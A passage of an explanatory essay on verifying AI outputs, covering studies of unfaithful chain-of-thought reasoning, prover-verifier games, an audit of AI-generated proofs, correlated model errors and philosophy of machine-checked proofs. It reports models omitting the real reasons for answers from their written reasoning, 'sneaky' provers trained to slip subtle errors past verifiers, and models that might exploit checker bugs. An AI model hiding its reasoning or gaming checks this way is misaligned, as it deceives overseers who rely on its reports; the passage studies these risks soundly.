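More structure among the candidates can remove the problem. Suppose there are 20 possible rules of reasoning and each candidate allows a different subset of them, so there are about a million candidates. A learner can allow only the rules it has seen in correct solutions. The number of examples it needs is then proportional to the number of rules, 20, and it still never accepts a step that uses a forbidden rule.

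The theorems assume that the right checker is among the candidates, which nobody can confirm for a large neural network, so they do not certify any existing language model as a checker. They do show that a good score on a fixed set of solutions is not enough to show that a checker is reliable if a producer can keep revising its work until the checker accepts it.

### A model's written steps as evidence

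The steps a language model writes before its answer can form a valid argument without accurately describing how the model reached that answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the total, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That explanation is a valid argument that the answer is 95, but it doesn't describe how the model got the answer.

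A second Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write long reasoning. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but not the main reason the model chose it.

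Both studies used models from 2025 and fairly easy tasks. On problems too hard for a model to solve without writing anything down, the text probably reflects more of the model's computation. A reader who wants to know whether the answer is right still needs to check the steps, because a faithful record can contain bad reasoning, and a sound proof supports its conclusion even if the model wrote it after settling on the answer.

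### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Training can make written solutions harder or easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using GPT-4-family models and grade-school math problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

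The researchers then trained the model, the *prover*, against a much smaller one, the *verifier*. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples that included the prover's attempts from earlier rounds.
2. The prover received instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for incorrect ones that did so.

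Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge within the time limit, although people had played no part in the training. By the end, people could judge them about as well as the original model's solutions, and far more of them were correct. The sneaky solutions went from having several obvious mistakes to having a single subtle one. People caught fewer of the sneaky solutions in later rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that the design of this part of the study may have been flawed.

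The success of training depended on the verifier's size. Training worked with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in their own initial training, but was unstable with a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict its mistakes.

The helpful prover, which learned to write checkable solutions, was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss a *legibility tax*, and they suggested separating the reasoning that finds an answer from the proof that supports it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this idea. One model learns to solve problems, and a second learns to rewrite the solutions in a form that a weaker checker can follow, without changing the answers.

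Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) apply a similar idea to debates between models. One model breaks an argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. This is meant to stop the first model from winning by hiding an error among so many claims that nobody can find it.

The 2024 experiment used easy problems with known answers. On harder problems, even a helpful model might learn to persuade the checker with plausible but faulty arguments. Recchia and colleagues built their collection partly so that researchers could detect this, since a count of right and wrong verdicts would not reveal it.

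### The August 2026 audit

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten AI-generated results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs of the main theorems. People still had to judge whether the written proofs were sound and matched the Lean statements. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) summarises 18 reports on the ten chapters. No serious error reported there in a main result has been confirmed on further scrutiny.

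That finding would mean little without an account of how much the reviewers checked. The audit therefore separates a confirmed error from three weaker findings: a necessary step that lacks adequate justification, an omission that a reader can fill in, and a part that nobody checked deeply enough to judge. It also describes the work on each chapter. Five of them show how much this varied:

| Chapter | What reviewers checked | What they took from earlier work or left open |
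|---|---|---|
| 1, on a bound for sphere packing | Signs, scaling and a fresh calculation of the main constant, about 0.6044 | They did not derive all the analytic estimates again |
| 3, on a group that is not "sofic" | The construction, in which they found no serious error | The proof imports earlier results, whose conventions need careful matching |
| 5, on the difficulty of computing permanents | The proofs and the choice of parameters | The proofs use established methods, so the reviewers asked for a clearer account of what is new |
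| 7, on finding the closest point in a lattice | The reconstruction of the argument and the calculation of exponents | Some calculations remain abbreviated |
| 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The overall argument, in which they confirmed no error | Several analytic steps are too compressed to check |

For Chapter 8, one reviewer recommended minor revision and another recommended major revision. The second reviewer found no counterexample but could not follow some of the steps, so Sienicki and Sienicki classify the verification as incomplete rather than averaging the two recommendations.

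Later research also supports some of the results. The theorem in Chapter 7 states that a certain problem is hard to approximate within a factor of *n*¹ᐟ⁴⁰⁰. A paper by Song raises this factor to almost *n*¹ᐟ⁸. If Song's proof is right and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's weaker statement follows from it, even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw. The support for Chapter 4 is less complete, because Zhou independently found one pair of groups that disproves the same conjecture, while OpenAI claims an infinite family of such pairs.

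The audit has its own limits. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one report each, and the 18 reports did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers. Sienicki and Sienicki disclose that they organised the project, contributed to the reviews and used AI to help write the summary.

They also had to correct one of their own reviews. An early report on Chapter 6 claimed that a condition in the proof was the wrong way round. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol in the formula, so the reviewer had analysed the probability of success instead of the probability of failure. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the original. The revised report withdraws it and explains the mistake.

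## Working out how much a passed check is worth

Most checks let some wrong outputs through, so a pass leaves some doubt. The amount of doubt depends on the check's error rates and on how often the producer is wrong.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 200 of them are wrong. A check catches 90% of the wrong ones and also rejects 5% of the right ones. It therefore passes 20 wrong outputs and 760 right ones, so 2.6% of the passed outputs are wrong, compared with 20% before the check. A rejection is less conclusive, because the check rejects 180 wrong outputs and 40 right ones, so 18% of the rejected outputs are right.

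Odds make the calculation easier to repeat. Before the check, the odds that an output is right are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. A right output has a 0.95 chance of passing and a wrong one has a 0.10 chance, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. The new odds are 38 to 1, so one passed output in 39 is wrong. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

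The result depends heavily on how many of the outputs are wrong to begin with. If only 10 of the 1,000 were wrong, the same check would pass one wrong output and about 940 right ones. It would also reject 9 wrong outputs and about 50 right ones, so most of its rejections would be false alarms.

To estimate a check's error rates, a reader can run it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. In tests by Recchia and colleagues, for example, o3-mini accepted 22% of the flawed medical solutions and rejected none of the correct ones. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 medical answers were wrong, 44 of them would pass along with all 800 correct ones, so about 5% of the passed answers would be wrong.

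### Adding a second check

If a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, passing it multiplies the odds that an output is right by 9.5 again, to 361 to 1. About 0.3% of the outputs that pass both checks are then wrong. But if the second check makes the same mistakes as the first, it passes the same 780 outputs, and 2.6% of them are still wrong.

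Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If the two checks accept wrong outputs at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of wrong outputs that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each check passes wrong outputs at a rate of 0.1 and ρ is 0.3, the share of wrong outputs that pass both is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037. That is about 7 of the 200 wrong outputs, compared with 2 if the mistakes were independent.

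| | Right outputs left | Wrong outputs left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| One check | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
| Two checks, independent mistakes | 722 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Two checks, correlation 0.3 | 733 | 7 | 1.0% |
| Two checks, identical mistakes | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |

Casting out nines and the similar test with 11 make a good pair because arithmetic shows exactly which errors get past both. With people or language models, we have to measure how much their mistakes overlap.

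### Programs written independently

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with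 those of a program they had tested extensively.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together.

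About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the answer when a computer rounds. Three points lie on a line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved versions from both universities, so sharing a university did not explain the overlap.

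They did not blame the specification either, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. They had tested only one fairly small program. They argued that assuming independence can make voting look far more reliable than it is, but they did not conclude that voting is useless.

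Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using various models and three programming languages. The agents made 69 attempts, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with an expected 115. The expected number is that high mainly because one very poor program failed 10,469 times. For the 17 Rust programs, the expected number was about 5 and the actual number was 419.

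The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. This mistake appeared in programs from several agents and in all three languages.

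Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, the one poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Taking the majority output of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. Changing the prompt barely affected how often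 programs failed together, and the overlap was greatest on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed.

### How often language models make the same mistake

With multiple-choice questions, we can check whether two models that are both wrong picked the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one of them, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, when random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to share a wrong answer when both were wrong, but so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

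The overlap can be even greater in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

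One can also express the overlap as a number of independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines a panel of nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula divides the number of judges by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other judges, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, adding more judges with that correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected.

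Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the test rather than in the models' answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered "incorrectly". All 37 chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six more. The paper attributes that agreement to flaws in the test. Anyone who measures shared mistakes should therefore check the answer key wherever nearly all the models choose the same "incorrect" answer.

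Agreement between two models is useful evidence that an answer is correct, but weaker than it would be if their mistakes were independent. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, two models both get 70 right and both get 10 wrong, and each gets 10 right that the other gets wrong. Each model alone is wrong 20% of the time. If they give the same wrong answer on 6 of the 10 questions they both get wrong, they agree on 76 questions, and only 8% of those answers are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident wrong answers that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared, but it goes too far in warning that agreement between different model families is not itself evidence of correctness.

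Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and also tried to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one way of reading the verdicts, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second checker may therefore be a better choice than one from a different family.

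Even without an answer key, a reader can detect some shared mistakes by asking models about both a claim and its opposite. For example, 61 cannot be both below and above 72, so two models that accept both claims share a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models' written verdicts both accepted were false. They could show that at least 11% were false just by counting contradictions. This method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

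### Rerunning a model until something passes

Rerunning a model until an answer passes a check can cancel the check's benefit. Suppose a model gets a hard question right once in 100 tries, and a user applies the check from the first example. In 10,000 tries, 95 of the 100 right answers would pass, and so would 990 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about 91% of the passing answers would be wrong. The user would get a passing answer after about nine tries on average and might never look at the rejected ones.

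More tries cannot raise the share of right answers among those that pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a user who makes *N* tries and picks at random among the answers that pass. If each try has a chance *a* of being right and passing, and a chance *s* of passing at all, the user ends up with a right answer with probability

(*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

In the example, *a* is 0.0095 and *s* is 0.1085. Ten tries give a 6% chance of a right answer, and more tries can't raise it above *a*/*s*, or 8.8%. With a sound checker, *a* and *s* are equal, so the chance approaches 100% as the user keeps trying. Three independent checks of the original quality would also reduce the share of wrong answers among the passes to about 10%.

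The formula assumes that each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of passing. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, the check may reject it every time or accept it every time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this limit by running a much larger set of tests on programs that had passed the small set supplied with each programming problem. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the larger set. For some models, that share was so large that unlimited tries could not match the accuracy of a single try by the stronger GPT-4o.

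They also worked out how many tries are worthwhile if wrong programs do harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. Easy problems usually produce a passing program within a few tries. The problems that remain are mostly hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

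Iyengar reports that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass, which sounds like the opposite trend. Across 17 models, the chance ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because weaker models write many more wrong programs. If every right program passes, about 12% of the passing programs are wrong for a weak model that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. The figure is about 3% for a strong model that is right 90% of the time and has 31% of its wrong programs pass. A user who switches to a new model should therefore measure the check's error rates again.

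### Combining weak checkers

Asking several language models to judge each answer seems an obvious way to improve a weak check. Iyengar tested it with published verdicts from eight models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The results were very different:

- On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. But it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. A pass had multiplied the odds by only 1.84 with one verdict, and with nine it multiplied them by 1.79.
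- On GPQA, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of right ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, this raised the share of questions with a right final answer by 4.8 percentage points.

A majority vote strengthens whatever most judges already believe about both right and wrong answers. It makes a pass worth less only if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones, as it did on MATH-500. Weaver, the system in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), instead combines many weak checkers into one score. According to Iyengar, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score was right on 86–93% of MATH-500 questions, compared with about 81% when the judges picked. On GPQA, it was right on only about 43%, compared with 46–49% when a single judge's verdict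 was used.

No single method was best on both sets, so Iyengar recommends comparing methods on a small sample of questions with known answers. A program used such a sample to divide a fixed budget between more answers and more checking. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice in every setting tested.

Another option is to use a panel only as a first stage. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs that judges share blind spots and sends their riskier acceptances to be checked against source documents.

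### When to pay for the expensive check

A careful check by an expert may be too expensive to use on every output. *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, a paper by Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, works out when such a check is worth paying for. A cheap check first gives each output a score from 0 to 1. The system then accepts the output, rejects it, or runs the expensive check and follows its result.

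A rule with two thresholds is provably best if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are right. Suppose the expensive check costs £1, accepting a wrong output costs £20 and rejecting a right one costs £5. For an output with score *w*, accepting costs £20 × (1 − *w*) on average and rejecting costs £5 × *w*. Accepting is cheapest when *w* is above 0.95, rejecting is cheapest when it is below 0.2, and the expensive check is cheapest in between.

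Calibrated scores can be useless. If a producer is right 80% of the time, a cheap check that gives every output a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but with these costs every output would still need the expensive check. The saving comes from scores close to 0 or 1.

Real scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The user chooses two limits: the share of wrong outputs that the system may accept without an expensive check, and the share of right ones that it may reject. For each output, the algorithm does the following:

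1. It accepts a score above the upper threshold, rejects one below the lower threshold, and sends the rest to the expensive check.
2. It also sends a small random selection of the high and low scores there.
3. It uses the results of the expensive checks to move the thresholds.

Without the random spot checks, the algorithm could keep accepting wrong outputs undetected. Suppose the user allows it to accept 5% of wrong outputs. Each time the expensive check finds a wrong output above the upper threshold, the threshold rises by 0.95 of a small step. Each wrong output at or below the threshold lowers it by 0.05 of a step. These movements balance when one wrong output in 20 is above the threshold. If the algorithm spot-checks only one high score in ten, it makes the resulting adjustment ten times larger to compensate for the nine it did not check.

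The guarantee requires no assumptions about the questions, the producer or the quality of the quick check. With high probability, both error rates stay below the user's limits plus an allowance that shrinks as the system handles more outputs. The allowance can be large. If the system spot-checks one confident case in ten and uses a step size of 0.05, the allowance at 95% probability is about 10 percentage points after 10,000 wrong outputs and about one point after a million. In the experiments, the error rates settled near the 15% target.

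One experiment used small Sudoku puzzles, with a check after each digit that the model proposed:

| Checking method | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both, with 10% error limits | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both, with 5% error limits | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both, with 1% error limits | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Expensive check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With 1% limits, the algorithm used 46% fewer resource-intensive checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest problems in a mathematics test, where the easily computed scores were less decisive. There, two resource-intensive checks per problem gave 60% accuracy, while checking every answer took 2.8 per problem and gave 63.5%.

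Kiyani and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only the average over all outputs, so errors could be much more common on one type of question than on others. The guarantee also assumes the expensive check is correct, so it doesn't cover that check's mistakes.

The limits also don't show what fraction of the accepted outputs are wrong. If the producer is right once in 100 tries and the system accepts 5% of wrong outputs, then in 10,000 tries it will accept 495 wrong outputs and at most 100 right ones. At least 83% of the accepted outputs will therefore be wrong.

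## Whether a check that nobody can follow in full gives knowledge

Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which would take five months to read nonstop at one line a second. Anyone who accepts the proof does so because it passed a program's check. The underlying doubt about whether this gives knowledge is older than computers, but philosophers have argued about the computer case since the 1970s.

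### Hume's regress

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), grants that the rules of mathematical demonstration are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. After finishing a proof, they should therefore also consider how often they have been wrong before, which gives only a probability that the proof is right. Hume thought mathematicians behaved accordingly, becoming more confident each time they go over a proof, still more when their friends approve of it, and most of all when scholars in general do.

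Hume treats long sums in the same way. Nobody can name the length at which a sum stops being certain, so even the addition of two small numbers must carry some doubt. Even a clerk who gets only one addition in 10,000 wrong has nearly a 10% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 additions. Hume says merchants therefore seldom rely on the certainty of numbers, and instead use the "artificial structure" of their accounts to make the result more trustworthy than the accountant's skill alone would.

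A person's estimate of their own error rate is also fallible, so it needs a check, which needs another check, and so on without end. Hume argues, as a sceptic, that each check must remove some confidence and that an endless series of checks leaves none. If he is right, nobody could know anything by proof, whether a person or a machine had checked it.

The argument fails at this step, because endless reductions in confidence need not add up to a total loss. If one doubt removes 1% of a person's confidence, the next 0.1%, the next 0.01% and so on, more than 98.8% always remains. A new doubt also need not reduce confidence at all. Suppose a mathematician estimates that 1% of their proofs are wrong, but thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The chance that a given proof is wrong is still 1%, because the two rates average 1%. Only the first step, from certainty to a probability,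 has to reduce confidence.

*Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called Hume's argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, also criticised it but agreed that reason cannot be defended by reason, which is hard to deny, since any defence would have to use reasoning. Hume answered that nobody can sincerely doubt all reasoning. He thought that people judge as naturally as they breathe, and that after a round or two of self-examination the reasoning becomes too strained to affect their beliefs. This explains why people keep their beliefs but doesn't show that those beliefs are justified.

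The argument shows only that every check, including a careful reading, leaves some chance of error. If knowledge required certainty, ordinary proofs wouldn't give knowledge either. The modern dispute is mostly about whether relying on a machine differs in kind from relying on one's own fallible mind.

### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than a month to show that a smallest counterexample could not contain any of them, and no person could check all of that work by hand.

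The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this made the theorem empirical knowledge. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain that for Tymoczko the proof needs an extra premise, that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Nobody can establish this premise *a priori*, meaning by reasoning alone, because it is a claim about equipment, like the claim that a thermometer works. The theorem would then not be known *a priori* either.

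Tyler Burge replied in 1998 with a comparison to memory. A mathematician writing a proof may use a lemma they remember proving that morning. The proof does not include the premise "my memory is reliable", and the mathematician may rely on their memory without testing it first, unless they have a reason to doubt it. Burge thinks the same holds for Appel and Haken's computer, because it carried out their reasoning, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which case it was checking and how. Testing the computer beforehand showed that it could do this reasoning, but the reasoning, not the tests, justifies the theorem.

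One weakness of comparing a computer to memory is that people have little choice but to trust memory, since nobody can reason at length without it and any test of it relies on it. People can test a computer from outside and choose not to use it. They also know that software often contains bugs, so they usually have some reason for doubt, and it is natural to ask for evidence of reliability, as Tymoczko did. Burge's argument does show that a proof can depend on a device without including a premise about it. Both philosophers agree that Appel and Haken knew the theorem, and the chance of an error in the computation is the same however that knowledge is classified.

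### A language model with a proof checker

Burge contrasts the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can understand. A long record of being right would give others good reason to believe the genius, but only the kind of reason they have to trust a weather forecaster. Duede and Davey put language models and other neural networks in the same category as the genius. Suppose a network has learned to recognise which graphs are four-colourable, has never made a mistake in tests, and classifies every graph on a mathematician's list as four-colourable. The mathematician has strong evidence that the graphs are four-colourable, but nobody knows what procedure the network followed, so it has not done the mathematician's reasoning for them.

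If the network instead produces something a person can check, that person can gain ordinary mathematical knowledge. In one case, researchers had a language model write programs to search for large sets of points with no three on a line, in a space where each point has eight coordinates and each coordinate has three possible values. The search found a set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record, and mathematicians verified it.

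A language model could write a proof in a formal language that is too long for anyone to read, and a second program could check each inference by the rules a person would use. Duede and Davey's main claim is that if people understand the checking program as well as Appel and Haken understood theirs, they know a priori from its acceptance that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true. They need not understand the model or the proof.

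Whether this applies to a real proof assistant depends on how much of it people must understand. Duede and Davey require that people know the procedure and can see how the code carries it out. Lean's rules are public, and an expert can read the kernel's code. But the kernel also depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. DeMillo and Lipton recall Ken Thompson's 1984 warning that inspecting a program is not enough, because people must also trust the tools that compile and run it. Duede and Davey can hardly demand that people understand all these layers, though, because Appel and Haken's program depended on similar ones, and the demand would therefore disqualify their proof of the four colour theorem as well as Lean.

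The kernel con-leche is a harder case, since Claude wrote both the program and the proof that it never accepts a contradiction. A user who has read neither could still argue as Duede and Davey do, because Lean's official kernel accepted the proof. But that argument relies on the official kernel, and someone has to understand at least one checker, however many are used to check each other.

Checkers can also have bugs, such as the one that let Lean's kernel accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. In Duede and Davey's account, people are entitled to rely on a checker only while they have no reason to distrust it, so news of the bug suspended that entitlement until they could run a corrected version. Users with ordinary proofs from honest authors had little reason to worry, since ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug. But if a proof comes from a model that might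 look for bugs, the user needs evidence about how thoroughly people have searched the corrected version for them, which is the kind of empirical premise Tymoczko described. Calling the resulting knowledge a priori is therefore most plausible when nobody has a motive to get a false proof past the checker.

### Trusting the author

In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran asked why mathematicians do not accept certain arguments that are very unlikely to be wrong. Don Fallis had pointed out that a randomised test can be less likely to mislead than a long ordinary proof. Easwaran answered that mathematicians want proofs to be *transferable*, meaning that an expert can be convinced by considering the steps alone, without trusting the author.

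To test whether 65 is prime, for example, we can pick a number from 2 to 64 and square it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 65. If 65 were prime, every starting number would reach 64 within five squarings. But 65 is 5 × 13, and most starting numbers never reach 64, which shows that it is not prime. Starting from 2 gives 4, 16, 61, 16, 61, and the last two numbers keep repeating.

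Now suppose an author claims that 65 is prime and reports that 8, 18, 47 and 57 all passed the test. All four do pass, because the square of each leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 65. Only five of the 63 possible starting numbers pass, so four random choices would all pass only about once in 25,000 tries. The report would therefore be strong evidence if the choices were random. A reader can repeat every calculation but can't tell from the report whether the author chose the numbers at random or searched for ones that pass.

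Mathematicians use a more general version of this test for very large numbers. A sceptical reader can rerun the test with new random numbers, but then relies on their own test rather than the author's argument. The record of an interactive proof has the same limitation. Transferability is therefore about whether an argument's strength depends on the author's honesty, not how likely the argument is to be right.

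A Lean proof is partly transferable. The reader doesn't need to trust the author and can choose which kernel to run, so, allowing for bugs, a proof from an anonymous or dishonest source is as good as any other. But an expert who relies on the kernel is not convinced by considering the steps. Compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also takes a very large computer, so most people have to take someone else's word that it compiled.

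### Proof as a social process

Also in 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that neither a list of steps nor a machine check makes a theorem credible. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem as they read its proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it elsewhere, and nobody does this with a long mechanical proof. In their 2026 paper, DeMillo and Lipton add that a single false statement in a shared formal library could undermine everything built on it.

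One of DeMillo and Lipton's examples of how much depends on definitions is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a smaller cubic hole inside gives 4. Euler had assumed, without saying so, that solids have no holes, and mathematicians argued for about a century before they found a suitable definition. The example is also a reason to use a proof assistant, since its kernel will not accept a proof that relies on an unstated condition.

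The social process is also less thorough than this account suggests. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026), a postgraduate mathematician, notes that no mathematician he knows of has tried to submit a proof with every formal step written out. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can check every result they use, so they often trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. When AI agents formalised the classification of finite simple groups, they found errors that many specialists had missed.

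Readers who can't check every line also rely on what Klowden and Tao (2026) call the "smell" of a proof in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. Authors who lack good intuition tend to make superficial mistakes, which are a sign that deeper ones may follow. Language models learn to write text that looks like a correct proof, so this sign is weaker in their work, and readers have more reason to use a machine check.

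DeMillo and Lipton's worry about a false library statement is sound in principle. But if someone finds such a statement, they can correct it and have a machine recheck everything that depends on it. Mathematicians have no comparable way to recheck the printed literature.

Machines can't take over the whole social process, however. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) develops an argument that James Fetzer made about programs in 1988. A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if it has a formal version of the question. Someone must then ask whether that version is faithful, and so on until a person judges that some formal text means what the question means. A kernel's result alone therefore cannot settle what a statement means. As with Hume's regress, this doesn't show that the remaining doubt is large, and it can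 be reduced, for example by proving familiar facts about a new definition.

Kallel and El Louadi's main case is one of OpenAI's ten results from August 2026, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups. A critic soon objected that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. According to Kallel and El Louadi, Lean proofs did not settle the dispute and may have prolonged it. Yet they report that the Lean statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. Lean had therefore checked that suitable groups exist, and the objection could hold only if the kernel had failed or one of the definitions was wrong.

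This reduced the question to whether 223 lines of Lean match what Connes meant. Across all ten results, the material a person has to read is 1/379 the size of the proofs. But it includes 218 definitions written for the project, and few people know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Four weeks after the release, Kallel and El Louadi could not find a specialist who had publicly judged the 223 lines. They conclude that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that unread proofs give no grounds for belief, but wrong that mechanical checking is futile. The case supports the narrower view that people need not read the proof, but someone has to read the statement.

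### Is it an appeal to authority?

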